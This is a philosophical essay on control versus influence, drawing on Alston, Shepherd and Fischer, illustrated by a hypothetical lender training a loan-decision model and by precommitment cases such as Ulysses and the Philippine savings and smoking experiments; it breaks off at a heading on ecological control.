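# Indirect and ecological control over systems that learn

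## Direct control, indirect control and systems that learn

Direct control is control over what one can do at once, just by deciding to do it. Indirect control is control over an outcome by first doing something else that then produces it. Philosophers developed the distinction while studying action and belief, and it also applies to machines that learn. Companies now use systems that learned from examples how to decide, and the people who own such a system rarely intervene in individual decisions. They choose what it trains on, what counts as success and when it goes into use. Some of this resembles what the philosopher Andy Clark calls ecological control, which is steering through well-arranged bodily, mental or external processes without managing each step.

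Raising an arm, opening a door and losing weight over a year are all things people do on purpose. A healthy person raises an arm just by raising it. To open a door, one has to push it, and the push works only if the hinges turn and the lock is off. Losing weight takes months of meals and exercise, with work, sleep and other projects in between, and the dieter cannot do it in a single act.

A course handout, *Doxastic Voluntarism, Pt. 2* (2011), uses these three cases to explain the philosopher William Alston's 1988 classification. Alston counted opening a door as direct control, because one can do it right away. Many writers now class it as indirect, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doxastic Voluntarism* (2024), because success also depends on the door. The newer usage suits learned systems better, since the difficulty with them is what happens between the owner's act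 and the outcome. On that usage, only the raised arm is direct control. The door is a quick case of indirect control. The diet is a case of long-range control, which is indirect control that needs repeated steps over a long period and still usually succeeds. Control comes in degrees, down to mere influence, and someone whose diets mostly fail has less than long-range control.

The handout also objects that Alston conflated two distinctions. The first is whether an outcome comes right away or only after a long and interrupted effort. The second is whether the steps taken cause the outcome or make it up. Eating less causes weight loss, but the chapters a doctoral student writes are the dissertation, so the student has long-range control in which the steps make up the result. Training a machine is like dieting because it causes later decisions without being part of them. The owner can therefore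 complete the training correctly and the machine's decisions can still go wrong.

Much of this literature concerns belief, since most philosophers think that people cannot believe something just by deciding to. People can still change their beliefs indirectly. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doxastic Voluntarism* describes someone who walks into a dark room believing that the light is off. She cannot will herself to believe that it is on, but she can flip the switch, and then she will believe it. She controls the belief by controlling the evidence it responds to. The case is easy because anyone with working eyes who sees the light come on will believe that it is on.

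### Causing an outcome and controlling it

Indirect control always works through causes, but a person can cause something without controlling it. John Martin Fischer (2010), in *Precis of My Way*, contrasts a driver who steers a car to the right with one who sneezes and makes it veer right. Mikayla Kelley, in *A Control Theory of Action*, uses the same contrast to explain what an action is. A wink is an action because the person controls the movement, unlike a twitch of the eye.

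Two cases in Joshua Shepherd's *The contours of control* (2013) suggest that the sneezing driver lacks more than a wish to turn right. In the first, which Shepherd takes from the philosopher Alfred Mele, a philosopher intends to knock over a glass to distract a commentator. The intention upsets him so much that his hand shakes and knocks over the glass. He wanted the result and his intention caused it, yet it was an accident. In the second, a baseball player called Frankie, who usually strikes out and has never hit a home run, shuts his eyes, resolves to hit one, swings hard and sends the ball just beyond the fence.

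On Shepherd's account, Frankie lacks the ability to repeat the hit when conditions are slightly different. If the ball had come in one mile an hour faster or an inch higher, or if his muscles had been a little more tired, he would almost certainly have missed. A player with control over the hit would have adjusted. Whether someone has control therefore depends on what would happen across many circumstances, most of which never arise, so a single success or failure is poor evidence either way. Shepherd imagines a basketball player whose well-aimed shot rolls around the rim and out, while a worse shot bounces in off the top of the backboard. The lucky bounce is no reason to think she had more control over the worse shot.

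Machines add another way for a person to cause an outcome without controlling it. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) point out that a person may intentionally make a substantial causal contribution to what a system does without being in a position to appreciate its real capabilities. They write chiefly about weapons, but their point applies equally to an official who approves whatever a program recommends.

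Fischer and his co-author Mark Ravizza divide control differently, by whether the person could have brought about something else. A person has guidance control when she acts from her own mechanism, roughly her own way of arriving at an action, and that mechanism responds to reasons. She has regulative control when she can bring about either of two outcomes. *Responsibility, Control, and Omissions* (Fischer 1997) illustrates the difference with a driving-school car that has dual controls. The learner steers right for reasons of her own. If she had shown any inclination to go elsewhere, the instructor would have steered the car right anyway, but she shows none and the instructor does nothing. She has guidance control of the turn because she is the one who steers, but she lacks regulative control because the car would have gone right whatever she did.

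Fischer concludes that moral responsibility requires only guidance control. Some philosophers reply that the learner could at least have tried to turn left, and that she is responsible because she had that remaining freedom. Fischer answers that this alternative is too slight to explain her responsibility.

Controlling an outcome in the world, rather than a movement of one's own body, requires a second link. *Responsibility beyond Control* (van de Poel and Sand, 2023) restates the theory as requiring that the person's act come from a mechanism that responds to reasons, and that the process leading from the act to the outcome respond to the act. The second condition means that if the person had acted differently, and nothing else had caused the same result, the outcome would have been different. For the owner of a learned system, training is a large part of the process from act to outcome.

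### How a learned decision system comes about

A hypothetical lender receives several thousand loan applications a month and wants a system to approve or refuse them. It wants few borrowers to default, or fail to repay, and it wants equal treatment of equally creditworthy applicants, meaning that two people with the same prospects of repaying should get the same answer wherever they live. A programmer could write rules for this, such as refusing anyone whose debts exceed half their yearly income. The lender instead chooses to build a learned decision system, whose way of deciding comes from training rather than from a programmer's rules. The lender is the system's owner because it has authority over the data, the objective, the training and the release.

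The lender starts by collecting the records of 200,000 past loans, each with the borrower's income, debts, postcode and years in the same job, and whether the borrower repaid. It decides which years to include, which columns to keep and how late a payment must be before it counts as a default, but it does not decide what the records contain. Borrowers repaid or failed to repay for their own reasons, and the file has no repayment records for people the lender refused, because it covers only loans the lender made.

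Next the lender chooses an objective, the score that training pushes the system to improve. Suppose the system has to estimate each applicant's chance of default. A common objective is to minimise a penalty, or loss, equal to −ln(q), where q is the probability the system gave to the actual outcome. If the system put the chance of default at 30 per cent and the borrower defaulted, the loss is −ln(0.3), or about 1.20. If it had put the chance at 90 per cent, the loss would have been about 0.11. This loss covers only the first of the lender's two aims and leaves out the second, equal treatment. The lender could add a penalty for unequal treatment, but it would then have to decide how to measure it and how many extra defaults to accept in order to reduce it.

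Then comes training proper. The system contains parameters, which are numbers that turn an application into an estimate. A very simple system has about one parameter for each column of the file, and the largest systems have many billions. They usually start at random values. A training program runs a batch of past loans through the system, computes the loss and works out, for each parameter, which small change would lower it. It makes those changes and takes the next batch. For a single parameter w the rule is

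new w = old w − η × (∂L/∂w),

where L is the loss, ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the loss rises as w rises, and η is a step size that the staff choose.

One step in logistic regression, the simplest kind of system, shows where the numbers come from. Let w be the weight on an applicant's debts as a share of income. The rule adds η × (y − p) × x to w, where η is the step size, x is the debt share, p is the estimated chance of default, and y is 1 if the borrower defaulted and 0 if not. Suppose a borrower has a debt share of 0.5, the system estimates a 0.3 chance of default, and the borrower defaults. With a step size of 0.1, the weight rises by 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.035, and the system now rates indebted applicants as slightly riskier. The size of the increase depended on the borrower's debt share, the default, the system's estimate at that moment and the step size. The lender's staff set only the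 step size.

After many such steps, every parameter has a value that nobody set by hand. The staff did choose the kind of system, its size and the length of the training run, and they can print out every parameter. The printout is informative for a system with a handful of weights, but in a large network no single number amounts to a rule about lending.

Some systems learn by acting rather than from a fixed dataset. The lender could, for instance, let its system decide on simulated applicants and reward it for each loan that the simulated borrower repays. The reward is then the objective, and the owner has to build a training environment, which consists of the tasks, simulations and feedback that the system learns from.

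Fine-tuning is further training of a system that has already had a long first round of training, usually on fewer and more carefully chosen examples. The lender might have its most experienced loan officers decide 5,000 old applications again and train the system to match their answers. It might also skip most of the first round by buying a general model from a supplier and fine-tuning it on its own loans. Either way, the lender chooses the examples and when to stop, but not which parameters change. A change that improves the system's answers on small-business loans may also alter its answers on mortgages.

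Before release, the lender tests the system on 20,000 past loans it kept out of training, comparing the system's estimates with what the borrowers did. To check for equal treatment, staff can change only the postcode on an application and see whether the answer changes. The lender writes the tests and sets the pass mark. It wants to learn how the system generalises, meaning how it behaves on cases unlike those it was trained on, but a test can only sample such cases.

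On release, the lender sets one more number by hand, the cut-off. If it approves everyone whose estimated chance of default is below 6 per cent, lowering the cut-off to 5 per cent will immediately turn some approvals into refusals. But the cut-off applies to all applicants together, and the estimate that puts a particular person above or below it still comes from the parameters.

A year later, the lender retrains the system on new repayment records. The lender chooses the date and the records, and the parameters again shift in small steps. This time, many of the records describe loans that the system approved, so its earlier decisions have helped shape the data it now learns from.

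Suppose the system refuses a baker who has never missed a payment. Nobody at the lender decided on that refusal, and nobody typed in the parameters behind it. But the lender chose the records, the objective, the tests and the cut-off, and those choices led to the refusal through training. Does the lender control the later decisions by setting these earlier conditions? Its relation to the refusal may be like the dieter's to the lost weight, or only like Frankie's to the home run. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that the makers of learning machines lose control over what those machines do. A year of few defaults would not settle the question, because almost any lender has few defaults in a boom.

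## When influence over a later outcome amounts to control

William Alston needed to distinguish control from influence because he was writing about duty. Many philosophers had held that a belief is justified when a person violates no duty by holding it. In "The Deontological Conception of Epistemic Justification" (1988), Alston replied that nobody has a duty to do what they cannot do, so this view makes sense only if people control their beliefs. He went through the kinds of control people might have over their beliefs and argued that they either lack each kind or have too little of it to matter.

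### Alston's four grades

Alston used "basic control" for the direct control people have over raising an arm, "non-basic immediate control" for the kind they have over opening a door, and "long-range control" for the kind a successful dieter has over body weight. Below these he put indirect influence, where people's actions affect an outcome without giving them control of it.

People do not have basic control over their beliefs. Perrine's *Strong Internalism, Doxastic Involuntarism, and the Costs of Compatibilism* recounts an example from Alston, who asked his readers to imagine being offered $500 million to believe that the United States is still a British colony. However much they want the money, they cannot form the belief just by deciding to.

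To have immediate control over a belief, a person would need to be able to do something right away that produces it. The obvious candidates are looking for more evidence and thinking harder, but neither changes most beliefs that come from sight or memory. They can make a difference on an open question, but Alston thought they give people control over whether they have a view, not which view they have. Someone who looks up when the last train leaves will then have a belief about it, but the timetable determines which belief. Similarly, a lender can be nearly certain that training a machine will produce some way of sorting applicants, but this falls far short of controlling which one.

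A person who wants to believe something can use long-range methods, such as reading only one side, dwelling on the points in its favour, keeping company with believers and, if doubts persist, trying hypnotism. Alston denied that this amounts to control, because it very rarely produces the desired belief. In the course handout *Doxastic Voluntarism, Pt. 2*, Selim Berker identifies the unstated premise that people who control an outcome, and don't just influence it, usually succeed when they try to bring it about.

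The classic example is Pascal's Wager, the argument that believing in God is a good bet. Someone who is persuaded by the argument but cannot believe at will may follow Pascal's advice to attend mass and take holy water. This may or may not lead to faith, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that such an unreliable effect on belief is better called influence than control.

The encyclopedia also describes a test that separates control from influence by intention. A woman who spends time with relatives of different politics may change her own opinions without meaning to. On this test she has only influenced them, because she was not aiming at any particular opinion. This test and the reliability test can give different results. A trumpeter who practises at midnight wakes the neighbours every time without meaning to, while Pascal's convert means to believe and may fail. Reliability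 is the better guide to what people are able to do, since the trumpeter would know how to wake the neighbours on purpose, but intention is relevant to whether people are using that ability now.

Richard Feldman and Brian Weatherson objected that people do control some beliefs indirectly. For example, someone can stop believing that a window is shut by opening it. Perrine grants the point but thinks it does little to weaken Alston's argument, because such beliefs are a small share of people's justified beliefs. People who try to change a belief indirectly almost always succeed if it is about their own windows and rarely succeed if it is about God, so whether people control their beliefs depends on which beliefs one counts.

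Perrine prefers a different reply to Alston, one that follows the philosopher Matthias Steup. On this view, people directly control a belief when it would change if their reasons changed. Perrine believes that he has hands, but if he woke with bandages at his elbows and nothing beyond them, he would stop believing it. This is Fischer and Ravizza's idea of responding to reasons, applied to belief. It may be a good account of the believer's own control, but someone who arranges conditions to produce a particular belief needs that belief to come about, so Alston's question about how often that happens is the right one for them.

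Berker also points out that Alston's distinction between immediate and long-range control conflates how long an outcome takes with whether a person's steps cause it or constitute it. Either kind of outcome can take a short or a long time.

| | Right away | Over a long, interrupted period |
|---|---|---|
| The steps cause the outcome | Pressing a switch lights a room | Exercise lowers blood pressure |
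| The steps make up the outcome | Raising a hand at a meeting casts a vote | Writing the chapters produces a dissertation |

The lender's work includes examples of each. Lowering the cut-off causes new refusals within seconds, and yearly retraining may reduce defaults over several years. Announcing a pass mark sets it immediately, while loan officers who decide 5,000 old applications a second time build a training file gradually. The risk comes more from causation than from time, so a ten-minute training run can go wrong just as a ten-week one can.

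### Control as a rate of success

If usual success is what separates control from influence, one can measure control by counting successes. Shepherd (2021), in *The Shape of Agency*, works this out in detail. The account starts from plans, meaning mental states that set out a goal, usually with steps towards it, and that move a person to pursue it. An agent has control of degree r over a goal, in a set of circumstances C, if and only if

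- the agent achieves the goal in a proportion r of the circumstances in C,
- C is well selected, and
- in every circumstance in C, a plan that includes the goal helps to cause what the agent does.

A companion definition replaces the goal with a chosen degree of match between the plan and the agent's behaviour. In Shepherd's example, Bill aims a dart at the bullseye in each of 100 circumstances. He hits it 11 times, comes within an inch of it 46 times and within five inches 82 times. His degree of control is therefore 0.11, 0.46 or 0.82, depending on how close a throw must be to count as a match.

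To be "well selected", a set of cases must be large enough that adding more would barely change the success rate. A set containing only Frankie's home run and one of his misses would give this hopeless batter a success rate of one half. Whoever chooses the set must also decide what stays fixed and what varies, and may give likely variations more weight. A player who is good with familiar darts in the local pub may do badly with other darts elsewhere. In *Agents’ Abilities*, Jaster (2020) defends the related view that having an ability means succeeding across a sufficient proportion of possible situations. One of her opening examples is the handstand, which some people can do but very few can do drunk.

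No single set of circumstances is the correct one for measuring an agent's control. Shepherd imagines an anxious agent who is getting tired, and whose success rate is 0.8 across one well-selected set, 0.7 across another and 0.26 across a third. Averaging these rates would hide the reasons for the failures, so Shepherd treats a person's control as a spread of rates rather than a single score.

People can have the control that these rates describe and still succeed by accident, without using it. In a case from the philosopher Donald Davidson, Jones tries to kill a man by shooting him and misses, but the noise frightens a herd of pigs, which trample the man to death. Suppose Jones hits nine targets in ten. He had plenty of control over whether the man died, and he got the death he wanted, but he did not cause it by exercising that control.

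Shepherd sets three requirements for a success to count as an exercise of control. The result must be within the agent's normal range for circumstances of that type, the causal route that produced it must lead to such results often enough when taken, and the agent's plan must be among the causes. Frankie's home run is far outside his normal range. Killing is within Jones's range, but frightening pigs rarely leads to a death. A low success rate doesn't make every success an accident, however. If an agent succeeds 4 per cent of the time, by the same route as in the failures, Shepherd finds nothing deviant in the successes, even though it is a matter of luck which attempts succeed.

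The measure applies equally to direct and indirect control, and Shepherd thinks the distinction matters less once we know the success rates. If a process with several steps works as often as a single act, there is no reason to insist on the single act. But more steps usually mean more chances to fail, which is why it sounds odd to say that an undergraduate has control over getting a PhD.

### Twenty training runs

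Suppose the lender adds a penalty for unequal treatment to its objective. Its target is that changing only the postcode should alter the decision on no more than 1 application in 100. It trains 20 systems on the same records, each starting from different random values, and tests every system on familiar applicants, who come from the towns the lender has always served, and new applicants, who come from a region it is about to enter. For comparison, it trains another 20 systems without the penalty. The table shows how many systems meet the target.

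| | Familiar applicants | New applicants |
|---|---|---|
| With the penalty | 18 of 20 (90%) | 9 of 20 (45%) |
| Without the penalty | 17 of 20 (85%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| Difference | 5 points | 25 points |

The lender has twice as much control over fairness among familiar applicants as among new ones if control is measured by success rate. If control means succeeding more often than not, the lender controls fairness among familiar applicants and only influences it among new ones. But if control is measured by how much difference the penalty makes, the lender has more control over fairness among new applicants. Most systems would have treated familiar applicants equally without the penalty, while the penalty more than doubles the number of systems that pass with new applicants.

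Shepherd's measure gives the lender a score of 0.9 on familiar applicants. It requires that the lender's plan help cause what the lender does, but not that the outcome would have been different without the plan. Shepherd's example of an easy success is an angel balanced so precariously on the head of a pin that any movement will tip it off. The angel's intentions produce only random movements, but whenever it intends to fall, it falls, and Shepherd accepts that nothing about this is deviant. That seems right, but the angel would presumably stay on the pin if it kept still, whereas the lender would usually meet its target without the penalty. Success rates alone do not capture this difference, but the condition that van de Poel and Sand take from Fischer and Ravizza does, because it requires the outcome to respond to the act.

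John Bishop, whose account Shepherd discusses, requires more than either. He holds that an agent exercises control only if different intentions, over a fairly wide range, would have led to correspondingly different behaviour. By analogy, the lender would have to be able to tighten its target to 1 application in 500, or relax it to 1 in 50, and get systems that met the new target. Shepherd replies that someone who could carry out only one exact plan might still control how it goes, though they would be unwise to change it. All 20 systems had the same target, so they don't show whether the lender could meet Bishop's requirement.

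Twenty runs is also a small sample. On familiar applicants, there were two failures with the penalty and three without. Five failures cannot divide evenly between two groups, so a penalty with no effect would still show fewer failures half the time. The 9 against 4 result on new applicants is better evidence, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the penalty's favour about 9 per cent of the time.

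The lender can also change the verdict by choosing its circumstances. Suppose that each circumstance consists of one training run and one group of applicants. If the two groups count equally, the lender succeeds in 27 of 40 circumstances, or 67.5 per cent. If familiar applicants make up a share s of the circumstances, the rate is

0.90 × s + 0.45 × (1 − s),

which rises above one half once s exceeds one ninth. By including one familiar case for every seven new ones, the lender could report that it usually succeeds. Shepherd's refusal to average is sound here, because an applicant in the new region faces the 45 per cent rate whatever happens elsewhere.

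Whether influence amounts to control also depends on who is asking. Shepherd borrows an example from the philosophers Manley and Wasserman about two objects. Giants can easily break the first, but no human can. The second breaks under light pressure, which giants cannot apply. Humans would call the second object fragile, while giants would call the first one fragile. In the same way, the lender's head office may care most about the towns where it does most of its business, but an applicant in the new region has no reason to share that priority.

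A high rate can also include accidents. If a typing error left the penalty out of one of the 20 runs, the resulting system might still meet the target on new applicants. The lender would get the pass it wanted, but systems without the penalty pass only one time in five. That pass would resemble Frankie's home run, even though it would count towards the total.

Success rates based on attempts leave out cases in which the agent fails to try. Storrs-Fox (2023), in *Graded Abilities and Action Fragility*, raises this objection to Jaster's account. In the paper's example, Emma is certain to take a red sugar ball if she tries, but there is a small risk that she will become distracted and not try. Her ability is therefore slightly fallible, although she never fails an attempt. The objection also applies to Shepherd's measure, which counts only circumstances in which the agent is acting on the plan.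 Suppose the lender had planned 25 runs with the penalty but dropped five when it moved the staff to other work. It met the target on familiar applicants in 18 of its 20 attempts (90 per cent), but in only 18 of the 25 planned runs (72 per cent). Organisations often drop plans for lack of staff or money, so the lower figure may be the better guide for them.

### Where to draw the line

Any cut-off between control and influence can look arbitrary. If succeeding in 11 of 20 runs is control and succeeding in 10 is influence, one lucky set of starting values can turn influence into control, though nothing important has changed. Only the extreme cut-offs avoid this problem, and neither works. If a single success were enough, Frankie would control his home runs. If control required never failing, nobody would have it, since even the best free-throw shooters miss 5 to 10 per cent of the time in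 games.

Alston's "usually" falls somewhere in between, but it has its own problem. Shepherd notes that making 40 per cent of three-point shots in games is an excellent record. A player with that record usually misses, yet nobody thinks the shots that go in are flukes. The example of Bill's darts suggests that this player has a great deal of control over getting the ball close to the hoop and less over getting it through.

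The natural reply to the objection is that control comes in degrees, so a measure of it needs no cut-off. J. L. Austin missed a short putt and insisted that he could have holed it in those very conditions. Storrs-Fox adds a professional golfer who has more of the same ability because hers is less liable to fail. In the same way, we can say that a success rate of 0.45 is half as much control as 0.9 without deciding whether 0.45 is enough to count as control.

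This answers the objection as far as measurement is concerned, but a yes-or-no decision still requires a cut-off. Shepherd's requirements for exercising control refer to "sufficient" frequency without giving a number, and Jaster's definition of ability relies on a "sufficient" proportion. Some questions that seem to need a yes or a no may be matters of degree. Storrs-Fox suggests that people often have less reason to do something the more fallible their ability to do it, which would make even Alston's link between duty and control a matter of degree. Other questions do need a cut-off, which can reasonably depend on what is at stake. Meeting the target 18 times in 20 may be enough for deciding who receives a brochure but far too low for a promise to a regulator.

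A cut-off on the success rate alone would still be a mistake, wherever it was set, because a high rate may have nothing to do with what the agent does. An agent who controls an outcome usually gets it when they try, and often would not have got it otherwise. By that standard, the penalty does not give the lender control over fairness in either group. Among familiar applicants, the lender can expect to meet its target, but the penalty contributes little to that. Among new applicants, the penalty helps a good deal but still fails more often than it works, so it gives the lender influence rather than control.

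The lender could do better by training five systems with the penalty, testing them all on new applicants and releasing one that passes. If each run has a 45 per cent chance of success, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of the five passes is 1 − 0.55⁵, or about 95 per cent. Without the penalty it would be about 67 per cent. The penalty is no more reliable than before, but the plan that includes it nearly always works. To tell which of the five systems to choose, the lender needs a good sample of applicants from the new region before release.

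## Precommitment: restricting one's own later choices

People often want to control their own later choices. In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses has to sail past the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. *The intimate contest for self-command* (Schelling, 1980) begins with the goddess Circe's advice that he stop his crew's ears with wax and, if he wants to hear the song himself, have them tie him to the ship. This works because Ulysses knows what the temptation will be, can foresee how he will respond to it, and is binding himself.

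The social theorist Jon Elster took the story of Ulysses as his model of self-binding in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). As the philosopher Bruno Verbeek states Elster's definition, people commit themselves when they act now in a way that removes some of the options they would otherwise have later. The economist Thomas Schelling starts from the motive in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command* (1982), describing people who know that they will want something later and want now to frustrate that wish. Expecting to want the late film would normally be a reason to ask for a hotel room with a television, but Schelling asks for a room without one and would even pay extra for it.

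A strict reading of Elster's definition excludes fines, since a smoker who must pay $100 per cigarette can still smoke. He took a broader view in his later book *Ulysses Unbound* (2000). Its first chapter, *Ulysses Revisited*, covers penalizing or delaying options as well as removing them. Precommitment in this broader sense means restricting one's later options, or attaching penalties to them, because one expects to choose badly.

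### What binding is worth

Suppose an agent counts immediate rewards at full value and all later rewards at half, regardless of the delay. Economists call this present bias. The agent can have 6 units of reward tomorrow or 10 in two days.

| | Value of the 6 | Value of the 10 | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged today | 3 | 5 | Wait for the 10 |
| Judged tomorrow | 6 | 5 | Take the 6 |

If the agent does nothing today, it will take the 6 tomorrow, which it now values at 3. If it binds itself to wait, it will get the 10, which it now values at 5. It should therefore be willing to sacrifice up to 2 units today to bind itself. It would accept a loss of up to 4 units if the loss came later, because it would halve that too.

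The agent has a reason to bind itself only if its preference will reverse and it foresees the reversal. An impatient agent that halved the value again for each further day would not reverse. Today it would prefer the 6, by 3 to 2.5, and tomorrow it would still prefer it, by 6 to 5. An agent that would reverse but wrongly expected to be patient tomorrow would give up nothing to bind itself, and would then take the 6.

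*Self-command in practice, in policy, and in a theory of rational choice* (Schelling, 1984) lists about a dozen devices that people use on themselves. One, shopping for food right after breakfast, only rearranges a person's circumstances and leaves every option open. Most of the others fall under four headings, and each would change what the person does tomorrow.

| Device | Example | Effect on tomorrow's choice |
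|---|---|---|
| Removing an option | Booking a room without a television | Only the 10 is available |
| Adding a cost | Paying $100 to a hated politician for each cigarette | With a fine of 2, the 6 is worth 4, against 5 |
| Delaying access | Giving a day's notice before smoking | The 6 arrives a day later and is worth 3, against 5 |
| Handing over the decision | Giving a friend the car keys | The friend chooses the 10, if they keep their word |

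Handing a decision to someone else works only if that person holds firm, and Schelling points out that American law gives them little support. For example, guests at a weight-loss camp cannot authorise the managers to keep them there after they ask to leave.

### Two field experiments

To find out whether people want such devices, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, worked with a rural bank on the Philippine island of Mindanao. The bank created a savings account called SEED (Save, Earn, Enjoy Deposits), which paid the same interest as an ordinary account but blocked withdrawals until the client reached a date or balance they had chosen. The researchers randomly assigned existing clients to three groups. Bank staff visited the first group to offer the account and the second only to encourage saving in ordinary accounts. They left the third group alone as a control.

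Of the 710 clients who received the offer, 202 (28 per cent) opened an account, although its only special feature was the restriction. The researchers had earlier asked clients to choose between 200 pesos now and 300 in a month, and then between the same sums in six and seven months. About 28 per cent were more patient about the distant choice, like the agent in the example. Women who answered this way were 16 percentage points more likely to open an account, but the difference among men was small and could easily have been due to chance. Another 20 per cent of clients were more patient about the near choice, so some of the answers were probably noise.

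After a year, average savings at the bank had grown by 411 pesos (about $8) more in the group assigned to the offer than in the control group. That is about 80 per cent of what clients held at the start, but the estimate is imprecise and only just significant at a lenient threshold. The average gain over clients whom staff had only encouraged to save was smaller and not significant. A few large savers can skew averages, however, and the offer also made clients 6 percentage points more likely than the encouraged group to increase their savings by over a fifth. This suggests that the restriction itself helped.

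SEED restricted withdrawals but did not require deposits, and a year later half the accounts still held only the opening deposit of 100 pesos. Clients could reliably avoid spending what they had locked away, but had much less control over how much they saved. The bank also offered automatic transfers into the account, which would have helped with deposits, but only 2 of the 202 clients signed up.

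Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) tested a contract called CARES with the same bank. Smokers deposited money in an account for six months and then took a urine test for nicotine. The bank returned the money if they passed and gave it to charity if they failed. Staff approached smokers in the street and offered the contract to 781 of the study's 2,000 participants, chosen at random. Only 83 (11 per cent) signed, but their average balance grew to about 550 pesos, roughly what they would have spent on cigarettes in six months.

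The most useful result comes from a surprise test at twelve months, when nobody had money at stake. Smokers offered the contract were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than the control group, depending on how the researchers counted people who did not take the test. Between 9 and 15 per cent of the control group passed. Even the lower estimate may overstate how much the contract helped those who signed. An increase of 3.4 points among the 781 people offered the contract is about 27 extra passes, but only 21 of the 83 signers passed. Either the offer helped some people who turned it down, or chance inflated the estimate. Most signers also had weekly visits from a deposit collector, so the experiment cannot show how much of the effect came from the money at risk.

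Of the 83 signers, 54 failed the six-month test and lost their deposits. If control requires usually succeeding, CARES gave smokers influence over whether they quit, but not control. A contract like this can also leave people worse off. Suppose the agent in the example expects to count later rewards tomorrow at 55 per cent of their value, but will actually count them at half. It expects to compare 6 with 5.5, so it sets itself a fine of 0.6, which looks just large enough to stop it taking the 6. Tomorrow it compares 5.4 with 5, takes the 6 and pays the fine, which leaves it worse off than if it had not bound itself.

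A later Philippine study, *When Commitment Fails*, suggests that people who only partly understand their self-control problems make this mistake, while those who understand them fully are more cautious about committing. In the CARES experiment, signers who failed had deposited about 280 pesos on average, compared with 1,080 for those who passed. This fits the same explanation, but people who had started smoking again also had a good reason to stop making deposits.

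### Whether the earlier self should win

The calculation of what binding is worth uses the agent's valuations today. By its valuations tomorrow, binding leaves the agent 1 unit worse off, because it gets something worth 5 when it could have had 6. Pelc (2026), in an essay also called *Ulysses Unbound*, asks how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust, the one who gave the order or the one begging them to untie him.

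One justification for restraining Ulysses is that he will thank his crew afterwards. Schelling tests this on a scene from an early film of *Moby Dick*, in which three sailors hold Captain Ahab down while the ship's blacksmith sears the stump of his leg with a hot iron. Ahab understands what will happen and begs them to stop. Schelling at first thought this an easy case, since he would thank anyone who did the same for him, but he came to doubt that thanks prove much, because they come from someone who no longer faces the iron. He concludes that people who hold Ahab down are taking sides, and that he knows no way to measure whether Ahab's life is worth the pain.

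Schelling also reports Elster's suggestion that usually one self plans ahead and tries to constrain the other, which cares only about the present episode. Elster treats this as a reason to regard the planner as the authentic self. His reasoning works for Ulysses and for most smokers, but it does not help when both selves make plans.

Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, describes a case of precommitment. A young Russian nobleman in the nineteenth century will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks her to revoke it, and in middle age he asks her to do so.

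Parfit distinguishes this case from addiction and from Ulysses at the mast, where craving or temptation clouds the person's judgment. The older nobleman may be thinking clearly, and may even be right if experience has taught him that the peasants would be better off under another arrangement. Parfit still thinks the wife could reasonably see herself as bound. On his view, a person's identity over time consists in psychological connections that can weaken, so she may regard the young man she married as someone who no longer exists and cannot release her.

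Beck turns this argument against Parfit in *Parfit and the Russians* (1989). Parfit holds that a promise can bind only the person who makes it. If the older man is a different self, the young man was giving away someone else's inheritance, which he had no right to do. The wife has also changed, and she may be no more bound by her younger self's promise than her husband is by his. Beck's objection seems right. The more the two men differ, the less the young one's plan looks like self-binding, but if they are the same man, he can change his mind.

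A better reason for siding with the earlier self is how long each preference lasts. The agent in the example prefers the 6 only on the day it is available, and prefers the 10 at any other time. Most cravings are like this, but the older nobleman's view may last for the rest of his life, so his wife cannot dismiss it as a lapse.

### Learning something new

Binding oneself can also go wrong when the original decision was sound but the facts have since changed. Schelling imagines a smoker who has arranged to pay a forfeit for every cigarette and then learns that he is terminally ill and may as well smoke. Someone who has given up their driving licence may need to drive in an emergency.

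The example can show how much this matters. Suppose there is some chance, p, that tomorrow will bring a medical bill that makes the 6 units worth 20 if the agent has them at once. If the agent is free to choose, today it values its prospects at 10 if the bill comes and 3 if it does not. If it has bound itself to wait, it gets an outcome worth 5 either way. Binding is better as long as

3 × (1 − p) + 10 × p < 5,

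which holds when p is below 2/7, or about 29 per cent. An agent that expects emergencies more often than that should keep its options open.

An exception for emergencies would be better still, if the agent could not abuse it. The agent's prospects would then be worth 10 with the bill and 5 without it. SEED let clients withdraw early for a medical emergency, a death in the family or a move out of the area. The bank required a hospital bill, a death certificate or a document from a local official, which clients could not produce just by wanting the money. Nobody used these exceptions in the first six months.

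Exceptions cover only the emergencies that people think of in advance, but a delay also leaves room for other changes of mind. Schelling's $100 fine applied to any cigarette smoked "except on twenty-four hours' notice". A craving would usually pass within that time, while the terminally ill smoker could give notice and smoke the next day. A delay would not have satisfied the young nobleman, because the change he feared would last. To guard against it, he had to make it hard for his older self to act on anything he learned in the meantime.

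### Binding oneself and binding others

Schelling asks whether a majority of voters may ban dessert in the dining room to discipline themselves. Even if they only want to control their own appetites, the ban also applies to people who voted against it and have no trouble with dessert.

Many writers see a constitution as a way for a people to protect itself against its own tendency to make unwise decisions, as Elster explains in the second chapter of *Ulysses Unbound*. Spinoza drew the parallel with individuals and cited the Persians, whose kings could not repeal established laws. Elster took up the idea himself in 1979, with some reservations, but later decided that he had taken it too seriously. A group is not one large individual, and the historian Jens Arup Seip had persuaded him that people in politics usually try to bind others and seldom themselves. For example, a majority that expects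 to lose the next election may write its policy into the constitution so that its opponents cannot change it. Even founders who accept limits on their own power mostly bind people who are not yet born.

The political theorist Stephen Holmes defends such limits by arguing that a group of people cannot decide anything together until they have settled how to decide, so founders who make the procedure hard to change help later generations govern themselves. This may justify binding those generations, but it does not make the limits self-imposed. Ulysses' crew can answer his protests by reminding him of his own order. Later citizens gave no such order, so whoever holds them to the constitution has to show that its limits are good for them or fair.

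Ulysses restricts both himself and his crew on the same voyage. He has the crew tie him up and then hears the Sirens' song, but he decides that they won't hear it and stops their ears with wax.

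## Ecological control: arranging one's surroundings

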